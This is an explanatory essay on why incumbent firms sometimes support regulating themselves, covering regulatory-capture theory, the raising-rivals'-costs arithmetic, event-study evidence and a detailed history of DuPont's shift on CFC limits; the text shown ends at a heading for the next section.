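# Incumbent Firms That Support Their Own Regulation: DuPont and CFCs, Philip Morris and Tobacco, and AI Licensing

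## Why an established firm might want to be regulated: the theory of 1971 to 1987

Firms usually resist new regulation because compliance costs money. But sometimes an incumbent, a firm already established in a market and usually holding a large share of it, asks the government to limit its own product. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the refrigerant chemicals called CFCs, announced its support for international limits on them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, backed the Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Since 2023 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies have asked for licensing or other safety rules, and their critics suspect they want protection from competitors.

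An established firm may ask to be regulated for several reasons. It may have come to believe that its product is dangerous. It may expect a rule in any case and want to help write it. Or the rule may hurt its competitors more than it hurts the firm. Economists worked out this last explanation between 1971 and 1987, mostly from American cases, and most later accusations of self-serving support for regulation draw on their work. All three explanations can be true of the same company at once. A firm's motive also doesn't determine whether the rule was good. A rule can save lives even if it enriches the firm that supported it, and the firm may fail to get the advantage it wanted or gain one it didn't seek.

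### Stigler and the market for regulation

Until the 1970s most economists held what is now called the public-interest view, that governments regulate to correct market failures. These are cases where ordinary buying and selling harms bystanders, as with factory smoke, or leaves buyers unable to judge what they are getting, as with unsafe medicines. In this view, any waste a rule causes is either a mistake or accepted for the sake of some other social goal.

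In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them.

When Stigler wrote, the United States limited petroleum imports, which cost American buyers $5 billion or more a year. He reckoned that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners did not ask for cash because anyone can build a refinery and claim a share of a subsidy, so they would have had to split the money with every newcomer. From this Stigler hypothesized that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. Industries also seek direct subsidies, official price-fixing and help against substitutes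 (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), but entry control makes these other favors last. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

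Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Someone who loses a few dollars a year to an import quota has no reason to study import quotas, and a politician who opposes the quota wins few votes by it. An industry that gains millions has good reason to supply what parties need, which Stigler listed as votes and resources. ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the University of Chicago center that bears Stigler's name, credits the economist Mancur Olson with the idea that a compact group of producers can get its members to pay for lobbying, while a scattered mass of consumers mostly cannot.

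Stigler's most persuasive evidence comes from the limits that every American state placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had an interest in low limits. Stigler compared the states by how many trucks farmers owned, how long the average railroad haul was, and how good the roads were. For four-wheel trucks, all three mattered, and together they accounted for about half of the variation in the limits. States where railroads depended on short hauls set tighter limits. But so did states with poor roads, as they should have if they were protecting the roads, so the limits reflected the public's interest as well as the railroads'.

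In his other test, Stigler examined eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, to see whether states licensed an occupation sooner where its members were numerous and concentrated in cities. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler himself called the results "not robust." This is weak evidence for a claim about regulation as a whole. The first weakness that an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists for the article is that Stigler "overclaims."

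Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended the theory, defends a milder version. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he grants that the same rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hold back competition. American law requires drug companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and a large company can bear the cost of the trials far more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many small banks to leave the business.

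Writers now call this phenomenon regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. An industry can get the state to tighten the rules on its rivals, as the railroads did with trucks, or to loosen the rules on itself. A company lobbies for a bill in the first case, and in the second it lobbies against the bill or for amendments that remove its substance. Because one company can do both to the same bill in the same month, people can't tell from the word "capture" alone whether to suspect a bill's supporters or its opponents.

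Large firms do not always do best in politics. When the government handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this was typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence with legislators than they have in the market.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In his account, Stigler says little about how politicians explain such laws to voters. Bruce Yandle addressed this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had joined a White House council in 1976 to review the costs of proposed rules. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but they often knew it already. He was more surprised that some industry representatives did not oppose the costly rules and were occasionally afraid that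 he and his colleagues would eliminate those rules.

He drew his explanation from the American South, where laws closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they shut legal competitors one day a week. The two groups could support the same laws without meeting or approving of each other. Regulators were content too, since a uniform closing day is easy to administer.

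Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* explained what each partner supplies. The Baptists give a public reason for the law, which politicians can repeat in speeches. They also watch that the state enforces it, which is less obvious but perhaps more valuable to the bootleggers. The bootleggers stay out of sight and pay for the politics out of the profits they expect. The partners care about different parts of the law. A Baptist might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would not, because he wants fewer sellers and as many drinkers as possible. The bootlegger's interest therefore shows up more in a law's details than in its principle.

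Yandle's best example of such a detail is the scrubber requirement in the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. Every new coal-fired power plant had to install scrubbers, costly devices that clean the exhaust, however clean its coal was. A limit on emissions would have let plants comply by burning cleaner coal from the West. The scrubber requirement removed the advantage of doing so, which pleased interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the East, and most environmental groups celebrated too. Yandle treats a mandated technology as one sign that bootleggers are involved. Another is grandfathering, which exempts products or firms already on the market from a new requirement that newcomers must meet.

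Once such a coalition has its law, the law is hard to repeal. Repeal would hurt the firms that benefit from the rule, so they will spend money to prevent it while their moral partner supplies the arguments. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with long service in government, found that companies which favored less regulation in general often joined coalitions against particular acts of deregulation. In Yandle's account, coalitions break up mostly because of changes from outside. Microwave and satellite links made the telephone company AT&T's protected business less attractive than the fields that regulation barred it from entering, so the company became less attached to the old rules.

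The theory is too easy to apply. Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "They are everywhere," and meant it as a point in the theory's favor. In his account of the 1997 Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases, the bootleggers include corn growers defending a fuel subsidy, the energy company Enron and eventually the European Union. But almost every law makes somebody better off. If anyone who gains counts as a bootlegger, someone looking afterwards will almost always find one, and finding one does almost nothing to explain why the law passed.

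Another of Yandle's cases has the same weakness. In the early 1990s, court rulings and federal rules closed more than five million acres of public forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its quarterly earnings rose 81 percent to $86.6 million. A firm can profit this way from rules it did nothing to bring about. Yandle's stronger evidence, taken from a newspaper, is that Weyerhaeuser had employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land other than its own.

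Dwight Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, instead challenges the theory with laws that seem to have no bootlegger. Many American states forbid sharp price increases after a natural disaster. These laws probably leave local merchants worse off, because although they discourage competition from outside sellers, whom high prices would attract, they also hold down the merchants' own prices. Politicians pass them because they know voters detest price gouging. Lee was answering a 2014 book in which Yandle and Adam Smith, an economist at Johnson & Wales University, had compared a moral appeal without hidden financial beneficiaries to a sailboat without wind. According to a summary by its publisher, the Cato Institute, the book concludes that "We are all at least a little bit Bootlegger, a little bit Baptist." That seems right about people, and it makes the theory even harder to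 test, because a company's executives can believe in the danger and also care about the profits.

### Raising rivals' costs

A testable theory has to say which rules would profit which firms, and by how much. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) provided a way to calculate this. It dealt with antitrust law, where the familiar worry was predatory pricing, in which a big firm sells at a loss until its small rival goes under, then raises its prices. The losses come first, the gains are uncertain, and the big firm loses money faster than its rival because it sells more. The big firm may do better to raise the rival's costs. A rival with higher costs cuts its output immediately, which lets the dominant firm raise its price or take more of the market right away, so the plan can be profitable even if the rival survives. Exclusive contracts, advertising races and government rules can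 all raise a rival's costs. Salop and Scheffman observed that a compulsory product standard might shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

A hypothetical incumbent sells 100 million units a year at a margin of $1 each, for a profit of $100 million. Its small rivals each sell 5 million units at the same margin. The government then requires safety tests, which appear to burden all firms equally because each must pay $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 10 cents a unit for the incumbent but $2 a unit for a rival, twice its margin. The rivals close, the price rises by $1, and the incumbent's sales fall to 95 million because some customers buy less at the higher price. The incumbent now earns $2 a unit, or $190 million, and pays $10 million for the tests, so its profit rises from $100 million to $180 million.

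The result depends on its assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Case | Units sold (millions) | Margin before the cost of the rule | Cost of the rule | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | $1 | none | $100 million |
| Rivals close, price rises by $1 | 95 | $2 | $10 million | $180 million |
| Rivals stay, price does not move | 100 | $1 | $10 million | $90 million |
| Price rises by $1, but demand falls sharply | 50 | $2 | $10 million | $90 million |
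| Price rises by $1, but the rule costs $1 a unit | 95 | $2 | $95 million | $95 million |

With sales at 95 million, the rule leaves the incumbent better off if the price rises by more than about 16 cents. If the price rises by $1, the incumbent could lose 45 percent of its sales and still be no worse off than before the rule. But if no rival leaves the market, a fixed cost doesn't raise the price, and the incumbent has to pay $10 million with nothing to offset it. If customers can easily give up the product or switch to another, the higher price drives them away. And if the cost of the rule grows with output, the incumbent's size no longer helps it.

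The firm can also raise its price by only $1 before a rival has reason to return. At the new margin of $2, a rival that could still sell 5 million units would take in $10 million, exactly what the tests cost. Any larger increase would make returning profitable.

Salop and Scheffman concentrated on costs that do grow with output. In their model a dominant firm faces a fringe of small competitors, and a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the fringe. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how buyers and rivals respond, which economists measure by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one percent change in price. If the dominant firm holds its output steady, the model gives:

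price rise = rise in rivals' cost ÷ [1 + demand elasticity ÷ (rivals' market share × rivals' supply elasticity)]

Suppose the rivals hold 20 percent of the market, their supply elasticity is 2, and a rule adds $1 to their cost per unit. If the demand elasticity is 0.5, meaning that buyers hardly react to price, the price rises by 44 cents. If it is 2, the price rises by 17 cents. If demand is perfectly elastic, so that buyers leave at the slightest increase, the price does not move and the strategy is worthless. The smaller the rivals' share already is, the less their costs affect the price, so a near-monopolist gains little from burdening its few remaining competitors, though it may still care a great deal about new ones.

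The 1983 model does not cover the $10 million test, which is a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, analyzed that case and found it more troubling. A firm can profit from a higher fixed cost even if its own rises as much as its rivals' or more, provided that a rival leaves or a newcomer stays away. In the textbook model of two identical firms that each decide how much to produce, each earns about $44 for every $100 that a monopolist would earn. If a rule imposes a fixed cost of $44 on each, there is room for only one, and the survivor keeps $56 instead of the $44 it earned before. The firm that pushes for the rule need not be the more efficient one, but it does need to be the one that stays, and an established firm can be more confident of that than a newcomer can.

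Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the original model to lobbying and found that rivals may not lose from regulation. In a competitive industry, the cost of the last and most expensive units sets the price. If a rule raises that cost by more than it raises firms' average costs, every existing producer can gain at buyers' expense, because the rule restricts output as a cartel would.

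The second concerns whom a firm would choose to burden. In the model, firms that stand to lose from a rule will spend up to the amount of their losses to stop it. A competitor that has built a factory has much more to lose than a company that might have entered the market next year but hasn't invested in it yet. Keeping out newcomers therefore provokes less political opposition than burdening existing competitors, and it does as much to keep the price up. This is probably the best explanation of why grandfathering is so common.

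Salop and colleagues also answered the complaint that such theories fit every case. This explanation of a firm's support for a rule can be rejected if the rule could not plausibly have raised both the firm's profits and its rivals' costs. Passing that test does not prove the explanation, because a rule can correct a real market failure and also raise somebody's profits. In 1984 they wrote that there was very little evidence on which of the two usually drives regulation.

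### The first statistical tests

Economists looked for that evidence in the stock market. An event study tests whether a firm's share price moved abnormally when news of a rule arrived. The researcher uses the share's usual relationship with the market to estimate its normal return over that period, then subtracts this from the actual return. The difference, called the abnormal return, is an estimate of what investors thought the news was worth to the firm.

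Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, applied the method to air-quality rules for smelters and to American limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. The cotton-dust case became the standard example. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its dust standard in 1978; the rule took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick found positive abnormal returns in twelve months of monthly data for fourteen textile firms. Investors apparently expected the firms to profit from the rule despite the cost of complying with it.

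Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, re-examined the same question using daily returns and a longer list of seventeen events in the rule's history. No single event moved share prices significantly. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the rule to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected, and the best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value. Larger cotton firms had no advantage over smaller ones, contrary to the theory's prediction.

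The second study looks like the better test because it uses daily returns around known dates, which are less affected by unrelated events. A twelve-month window also captures everything else that happened in the textile business that year, and fourteen firms in one industry tend to rise and fall together, so they count as fewer than fourteen independent observations. But the estimate of 23 percent is imprecise, since Hughes and colleagues could not rule out a loss too small to detect. The most famous early finding that regulation benefited the firms it regulated did not hold up well, and no solid finding replaced it.

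Longer-run evidence that doesn't rely on share prices suggests a different conclusion. Feroz and colleagues compared what textile and clothing firms earned with their assets and costs for each year from 1974 to 1991. The surviving firms became more efficient after 1981, large firms more than small ones, and the number of firms fell throughout. Many firms had met the standard by buying modern machinery that was also more productive. These results are consistent with the rule favoring large firms, but also with growing foreign competition driving out the weakest mills and leaving the strong ones in the sample.

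These findings don't show whether the workers were better off. The economist Kip Viscusi's *Cotton dust regulation* (1985) found that the standard had improved their health as expected and had cost much less than OSHA originally predicted. Viscusi still judged the cost far too high for the benefit, and thought that other methods could have achieved much the same more cheaply. The same rule may therefore have lowered share prices, favored the larger surviving firms, helped the workers and wasted money.

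Bartel and Thomas took a broader approach in *Predation through Regulation*, a 1985 working paper published in a journal in 1987. They studied how wages and profits in American manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1978 were related to two measures of regulatory burden, OSHA fines and spending on pollution control. They expected regulation to hurt industries made up of small, non-union firms in the South and West, and to hurt others less or even help them. One reason was that large plants spread the cost of compliance over more output. Another was that OSHA had inspected small and non-union firms more heavily, relative to their workforce.

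The results were mostly in the expected direction. The effect of regulation on wages differed by 5.4 percent of the average wage between the industries with the smallest and largest shares of their workers in the North and Midwest. The effect on profits differed by 12.8 percent between the least and most unionized industries. Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionized firms in the North were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, non-union firms further south.

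Bartel and Thomas's own figures on firm size and profits support a weaker conclusion. For an industry with average unionization and an average location, the estimated effect of regulation on profits was negative at every size they reported. Larger size reduced the loss, but that benefit ended at about 205 employees per establishment. Where profits did rise, the increase was associated with unionization and location. The data also described whole industries, so any transfer between firms within an industry has to be inferred. Bartel and Thomas acknowledged that their case for calling the rules predatory was incomplete because they had not weighed the benefits to the public.

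Share prices can show only whether investors expected a piece of news to raise or lower a firm's future profits. If investors already thought a rule 80 percent likely, its passage will move the price by only a fifth of the rule's full effect, so a small reaction may mean that the effect was small or that investors had predicted the rule. Investors can also be wrong about how a rule will work out. Share prices don't show why managers supported the rule or how it affected people who did not own the shares. Data on entry, exit and market shares before and after a rule take longer to gather but are often better evidence, and economists have since used them to study privacy law.

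### Five questions for each case

A company's own account of its motives is weak evidence, and so is its critics' account. The theory suggests better places to look.

1. Does the firm gain relative to its rivals? This takes numbers on costs, prices and sales, of the kind in the example above. If the rule burdens the incumbent as heavily as everyone else and nobody leaves the market, raising rivals' costs is the wrong explanation. If the firm does gain, it had a reason to want the rule, which is some way short of showing that it acted on that reason.

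2. Do rivals oppose the rule? Companies usually know their own interests, so loud opposition from competitors suggests that they expect to lose. Quiet is harder to read. The whole industry may stand to profit, and the firms with the most to lose may be ones that nobody has founded yet.

3. Did support follow the advantage, or follow the expectation that regulation was coming anyway? The order of events matters here. A firm that changes sides soon after it acquires a product the rule would favor invites one reading. A firm that changes sides once a rule looks certain may only be limiting its losses, since a rule it helped to write will probably suit it better than one it fought to the end. The two can happen within months of each other, and then the dates alone will not decide it.

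4. Did the firm seek clauses that the stated purpose does not need? Cleaner air did not require scrubbers on plants that burned clean coal. An exemption for products already on sale may have a good reason, such as the cost of testing all of them at once, but somebody should be able to state that reason in terms of the harm the law is meant to prevent.

5. Did it also support rules that cost it something? Some cost proves little, because paying $10 million to gain $90 million is the whole idea. The telling case is a rule that costs the firm more per unit than it costs its rivals, or one that gives it no shelter from newcomers. Yandle's example was a tax on emissions. He asked whether anyone could name a company that had lobbied for one, and joked that the only people who ever do are economists, who expect the bill to go to somebody else.

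## DuPont from opposing CFC limits to supporting them, 1974 to 1986

DuPont opposed broad limits on CFCs for twelve years before it asked for them. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap to make, do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and used them to clean microchips. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over the years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom out of an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then gives that atom up to a free oxygen atom and can start again, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, causing more skin cancer, more cataracts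 and damage to crops.

### A large share of a poor business

DuPont sold its CFCs under the brand name Freon. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) puts its share of production capacity in the mid-1970s at more than half in the United States and nearly a quarter worldwide, and its market shares were much the same in 1985. But CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year, roughly 2 percent of DuPont's sales. Large customers got steep discounts, and the business's after-tax profit was 1.6 percent of its sales in the late 1970s and about 3 percent in the early 1980s, or $18 million a year on sales of $600 million.

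The original CFC patents expired in the 1940s, so patent expiry, a common explanation for DuPont's change of mind, doesn't explain its timing. The lack of patents does help to explain the thin margins. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, made a version of the patent argument in 1990. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company, he said the industry backed a treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the replacements would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision, which is consistent with the expiry dates.

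### The promise of 1975 and the end of the spray can

In 1972 DuPont invited the world's other CFC makers to discuss where the chemicals went after release. Nineteen companies then set up a joint research fund, which eventually paid for at least $20 million of outside research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman et al., 2018). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone. No measured loss of ozone yet supported it.

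DuPont responded with a New York Times advertisement in June 1975, promising to stop making the offending compounds "should reputable evidence show" that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Company officials told Congress much the same. About two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish," according to *Du Pont*. The promise committed DuPont to little as long as DuPont decided which evidence was reputable. Its officials also asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

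In 1975 the household products company S.C. Johnson announced that it would give up CFC sprays, and other large companies followed. Spray cans then used about half of all output of the two main CFCs, and cheaper propellants were available. By the time federal agencies banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, almost every American aerosol manufacturer had already switched propellants.

Most European governments refused to follow the American ban on CFCs in spray cans. ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for that use, while American producers had more factories than they could use and could not raise their prices. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American firms lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. DuPont therefore knew from experience that it could lose market share to foreign producers if only the United States restricted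 CFCs.

### Why the substitutes stayed in the laboratory

Chemists could quickly guess that a replacement would have to resemble a CFC closely enough to boil and condense at useful temperatures, but contain less chlorine or none. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, the standard refrigerant, with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which damages ozone less. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Another chlorine-free compound, HFC-134a, became the leading candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioners.

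DuPont researched substitutes for CFCs in the second half of the 1970s. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) puts the cost at about $70 million, though another estimate of $3 million to $4 million a year implies a much smaller program. DuPont's scientists found several compounds that might work, but all had drawbacks. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs, and DuPont helped to organize CFC producers and users into a lobby against the plan, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 with little interest in new environmental rules. By about that year DuPont and the other producers had stopped their work on substitutes, because they had less reason to continue it. National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 further weakened the case for substitutes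 by cutting the predicted loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 percent, from 16 percent in an earlier Academy report.

They stopped because they expected no one to buy the substitutes. Dugoua (2021) reports in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* that manufacturers expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. An expert team that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated three to five times as much, when CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Maxwell and Briscoe give projected prices of five to ten times those of CFCs.

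While CFCs are legal and plentiful, no single refrigerator manufacturer has much reason to switch to a more expensive substitute. Suppose each refrigerator uses 200 grams of coolant. At $1.50 a kilogram, the CFC costs 30 cents, and a substitute at four times the price costs $1.20. A manufacturer making a million refrigerators a year would pay an extra $900,000, and would also have to redesign the compressor, for refrigerators that cool no better. The benefit to the ozone layer would go to everyone, including the customers of competitors who kept using CFCs. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." But if the law makes every manufacturer switch, an extra 90 cents per refrigerator will deter few buyers, and the substitute can sell at a high price.

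DuPont faced the same problem on a larger scale. Each CFC substitute required hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, and any rival could make that investment worthless by continuing to sell CFCs.

### What changed in 1985 and 1986

In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone but did not limit any chemical. That May, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and scientists did not settle whether industrial chlorine was responsible until after the treaty negotiations of 1987. The image of a hole in the sky still revived public alarm, and by 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts.

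In June 1986, Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist there, reviewed the science again. They knew from industry production figures that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for lost aerosol sales. When they put continued growth into the standard models, nearly every scenario ended in a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

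At the same time, EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. The Alliance endorsed mild international controls in August 1986, and DuPont followed in September.

New scientific work and fear of regulation reached DuPont in the same months, and historians weigh them differently. Peter Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) gives most of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who persuaded both the American government and DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe, who drew partly on conversations with DuPont officials, put more weight on money, arguing that the company saw a chance to replace a cheap bulk chemical with specialty products that few competitors could make. The June assessment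 is good evidence that the science mattered, since the company did the work before it announced anything. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because the managers who read it also knew how little Freon earned.

### The position statement of September 1986

DuPont set out its new policy in a statement that Joseph Glas, director of the Freon division, circulated with a letter dated 26 September 1986. He conceded less than later accounts suggest, writing that existing CFC emissions posed no immediate hazard and that measurements showed no persistent change in the world's total ozone over twenty years. He did not mention the Antarctic ozone hole. When the journal Environmental Conservation printed the statement, its editor added a footnote referring readers to a comment by Rowland.

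Glas based his case for limits on the growth of CFC emissions. All the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their current level, and no one could say what rate of growth was safe. Because finding out might take decades, he concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs." He did not specify a limit or a date for one, and he did not propose a ban or even a reduction.

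Glas was more encouraging about substitutes. DuPont's earlier research had found several environmentally safe compounds that suited some existing uses. Factories already made one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities, and it could replace CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners if someone developed the equipment. But "neither the market-place nor regulatory policy" had given anyone a reason to develop that equipment or to commercialize the other compounds. Glas wrote that with the right incentives, alternatives could be on sale in volume in roughly five years, allowing time to finish the toxicity tests, build plants and adapt customers' machines.

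He did not specify the incentives. Subsidies could have worked, but given the refrigerator arithmetic, the obvious incentive was a limit on cheap CFCs. The passage reads most naturally as an offer by DuPont to supply substitutes if governments restricted CFCs. Environmental groups used it to push for faster action than DuPont wanted. Once the largest producer had said that substitutes were five years away, these groups and the EPA could argue for phasing out CFCs within a decade, whereas DuPont's officials preferred twenty or thirty years.

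A freeze could also have raised DuPont's profits without a substitute. If demand for CFCs would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, and buyers cut their use by only 1 percent for every 2 percent rise in price, then holding output constant would raise the price by about a third in five years. Maxwell and Briscoe note that an outsider might have seen the proposal as a way to prop up prices for a weak product. They don't present this as DuPont's motive, but it would have been a simpler way to profit than secretly inventing a substitute, as the popular story has it, and it would have worked for every producer that received a share of the permitted output.

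### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

Glas supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention, with limits that would bind all the main producing countries, because the environmental problem was global and controls raised "significant trade and economic equity questions." He also asked the EPA to work out its policy with a committee of producers, users, environmentalists and government agencies, so that any further American rules would be consistent with the international agreement. The next year, DuPont told Congress there was no "immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation."

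DuPont had a sound environmental reason to prefer a treaty to a national rule. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people release them, so American cuts would have achieved little if other countries had increased their output. DuPont also had commercial reasons. A national rule would have reduced its sales in its largest market, as the aerosol ban had done, while ICI and Atochem kept their sales. CFCs were too cheap to be worth shipping far, so European firms might not have taken many of DuPont's American customers. But they would have kept earning from CFCs while DuPont paid to develop replacements that only Americans had to buy. Under a treaty, DuPont could spread the same research and factory costs over sales in Europe and Japan too.

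A worldwide limit would also have hurt European producers in a way it could no longer hurt DuPont, because spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up and by 1986 those customers were mostly European. This is an inference from the market figures, and no document shows that DuPont's managers planned it. But DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol of 1987 depended partly on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. That could mean that DuPont wanted to raise its rivals' costs, or only that it did not want to repeat 1978. A treaty would also probably be milder and slower than what the EPA might impose alone, and Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont preferred it for that reason as well.

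### Did DuPont already have a substitute?

In the popular version, DuPont developed a replacement and then called for a ban on the old product. According to an editorial quoted in Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories*, DuPont rolled out replacements "at a decent price" in the 1980s. Roger Pielke Jr., a science policy scholar, gives the most careful form of the argument in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. He writes that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976, patented a way of making it in 1980, and applied for more than twenty patents on alternatives just before and after the Montreal Protocol. He finds it "no wonder" that the company supported regulation.

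Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of ozone policy, rejects the story in a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He agrees that by the late 1970s several companies had possible ways of making the likely compounds. But in 1979 DuPont reported serious problems with all of them. It said they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. When asked again at an EPA workshop in mid-1986, DuPont gave the same answer, having done no research since 1979. In Parson's account, the breakthroughs came from early 1988 onward, many of them small and specific to one use, and the threat of regulation drove the work. Pielke called these claims "way overstated" in a response printed in *Lost in ozone again* (2011).

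The two mainly disagree about when a chemical counts as available. A patent on a process shows that chemists know how to make a compound, but not that it is safe to breathe for years, that a factory can make it at a tolerable price, or that it will work with the oils and seals of an existing compressor. In March 1988, eighteen months after the position statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* quoted Steed as still only "optimistic" about HFC-134a. DuPont expected safety tests to take at least five more years, and it had recently abandoned a promising solvent for electronics that proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. A plastics trade magazine had already reported in July 1987 that DuPont had ruled out some of its "on-the-shelf" compounds as too toxic. Lawyers later read that passage out at a trial, and McSpotlight (1994) published it.

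DuPont might have hidden its best work on CFC substitutes. Dugoua tested for this by counting American patents that mention any of fourteen substitutes. Companies with finished but secret inventions should have filed a burst of patents once the treaty made them valuable. The count was low and flat before 1987, then climbed steadily for years. This is good evidence against a secret held across the whole industry, but weaker evidence about DuPont alone, because twenty or so patents from one company would hardly show in a total that reached the hundreds each year. Stronger evidence comes from late 1987 and early 1988, when thirteen producers from around the world agreed to pool their toxicity and environmental tests. A company with a finished product would have had little reason to join them.

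The prospect of substitutes played some part in DuPont's 1986 shift, although Parson says the shift was "not a bit about availability of alternatives." Glas gave substitutes their own section, and his estimate of five years was half the ten in the 1979 report. DuPont also restarted its research in 1986, before there was a treaty. It did not yet have a substitute to sell, but it had a list of candidates, some process patents, a large research staff and reason to think it would do well against competitors in developing one. In 1989 DuPont announced that it would begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, slightly sooner than Glas had estimated.

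DuPont's European competitors suspected at the time that it had made a technical breakthrough, because they saw no other reason for the largest producer to ask for limits on its own chemical. Parson traces the first printed version of this story to a 1993 article by two researchers who repeated what ICI executives had told them in interviews. His description fits an article that Maxwell and Sanford Weiner published that year. If Parson meant that article, Maxwell later made a weaker claim, since in 1997 he and Briscoe reported the breakthrough only as something the Europeans had feared.

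ICI and Atochem wanted to keep selling CFCs. They still had the aerosol trade that American producers had lost, and their governments were under less pressure at home. Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as obstructive and slow to accept the science even after governments had signed the treaty, and Falkner records that Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. European producers as a group reluctantly accepted DuPont's case for a worldwide limit, provided the limit was high enough for output to keep growing.

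## What the CFC phase-out did for DuPont, 1987 to 2026

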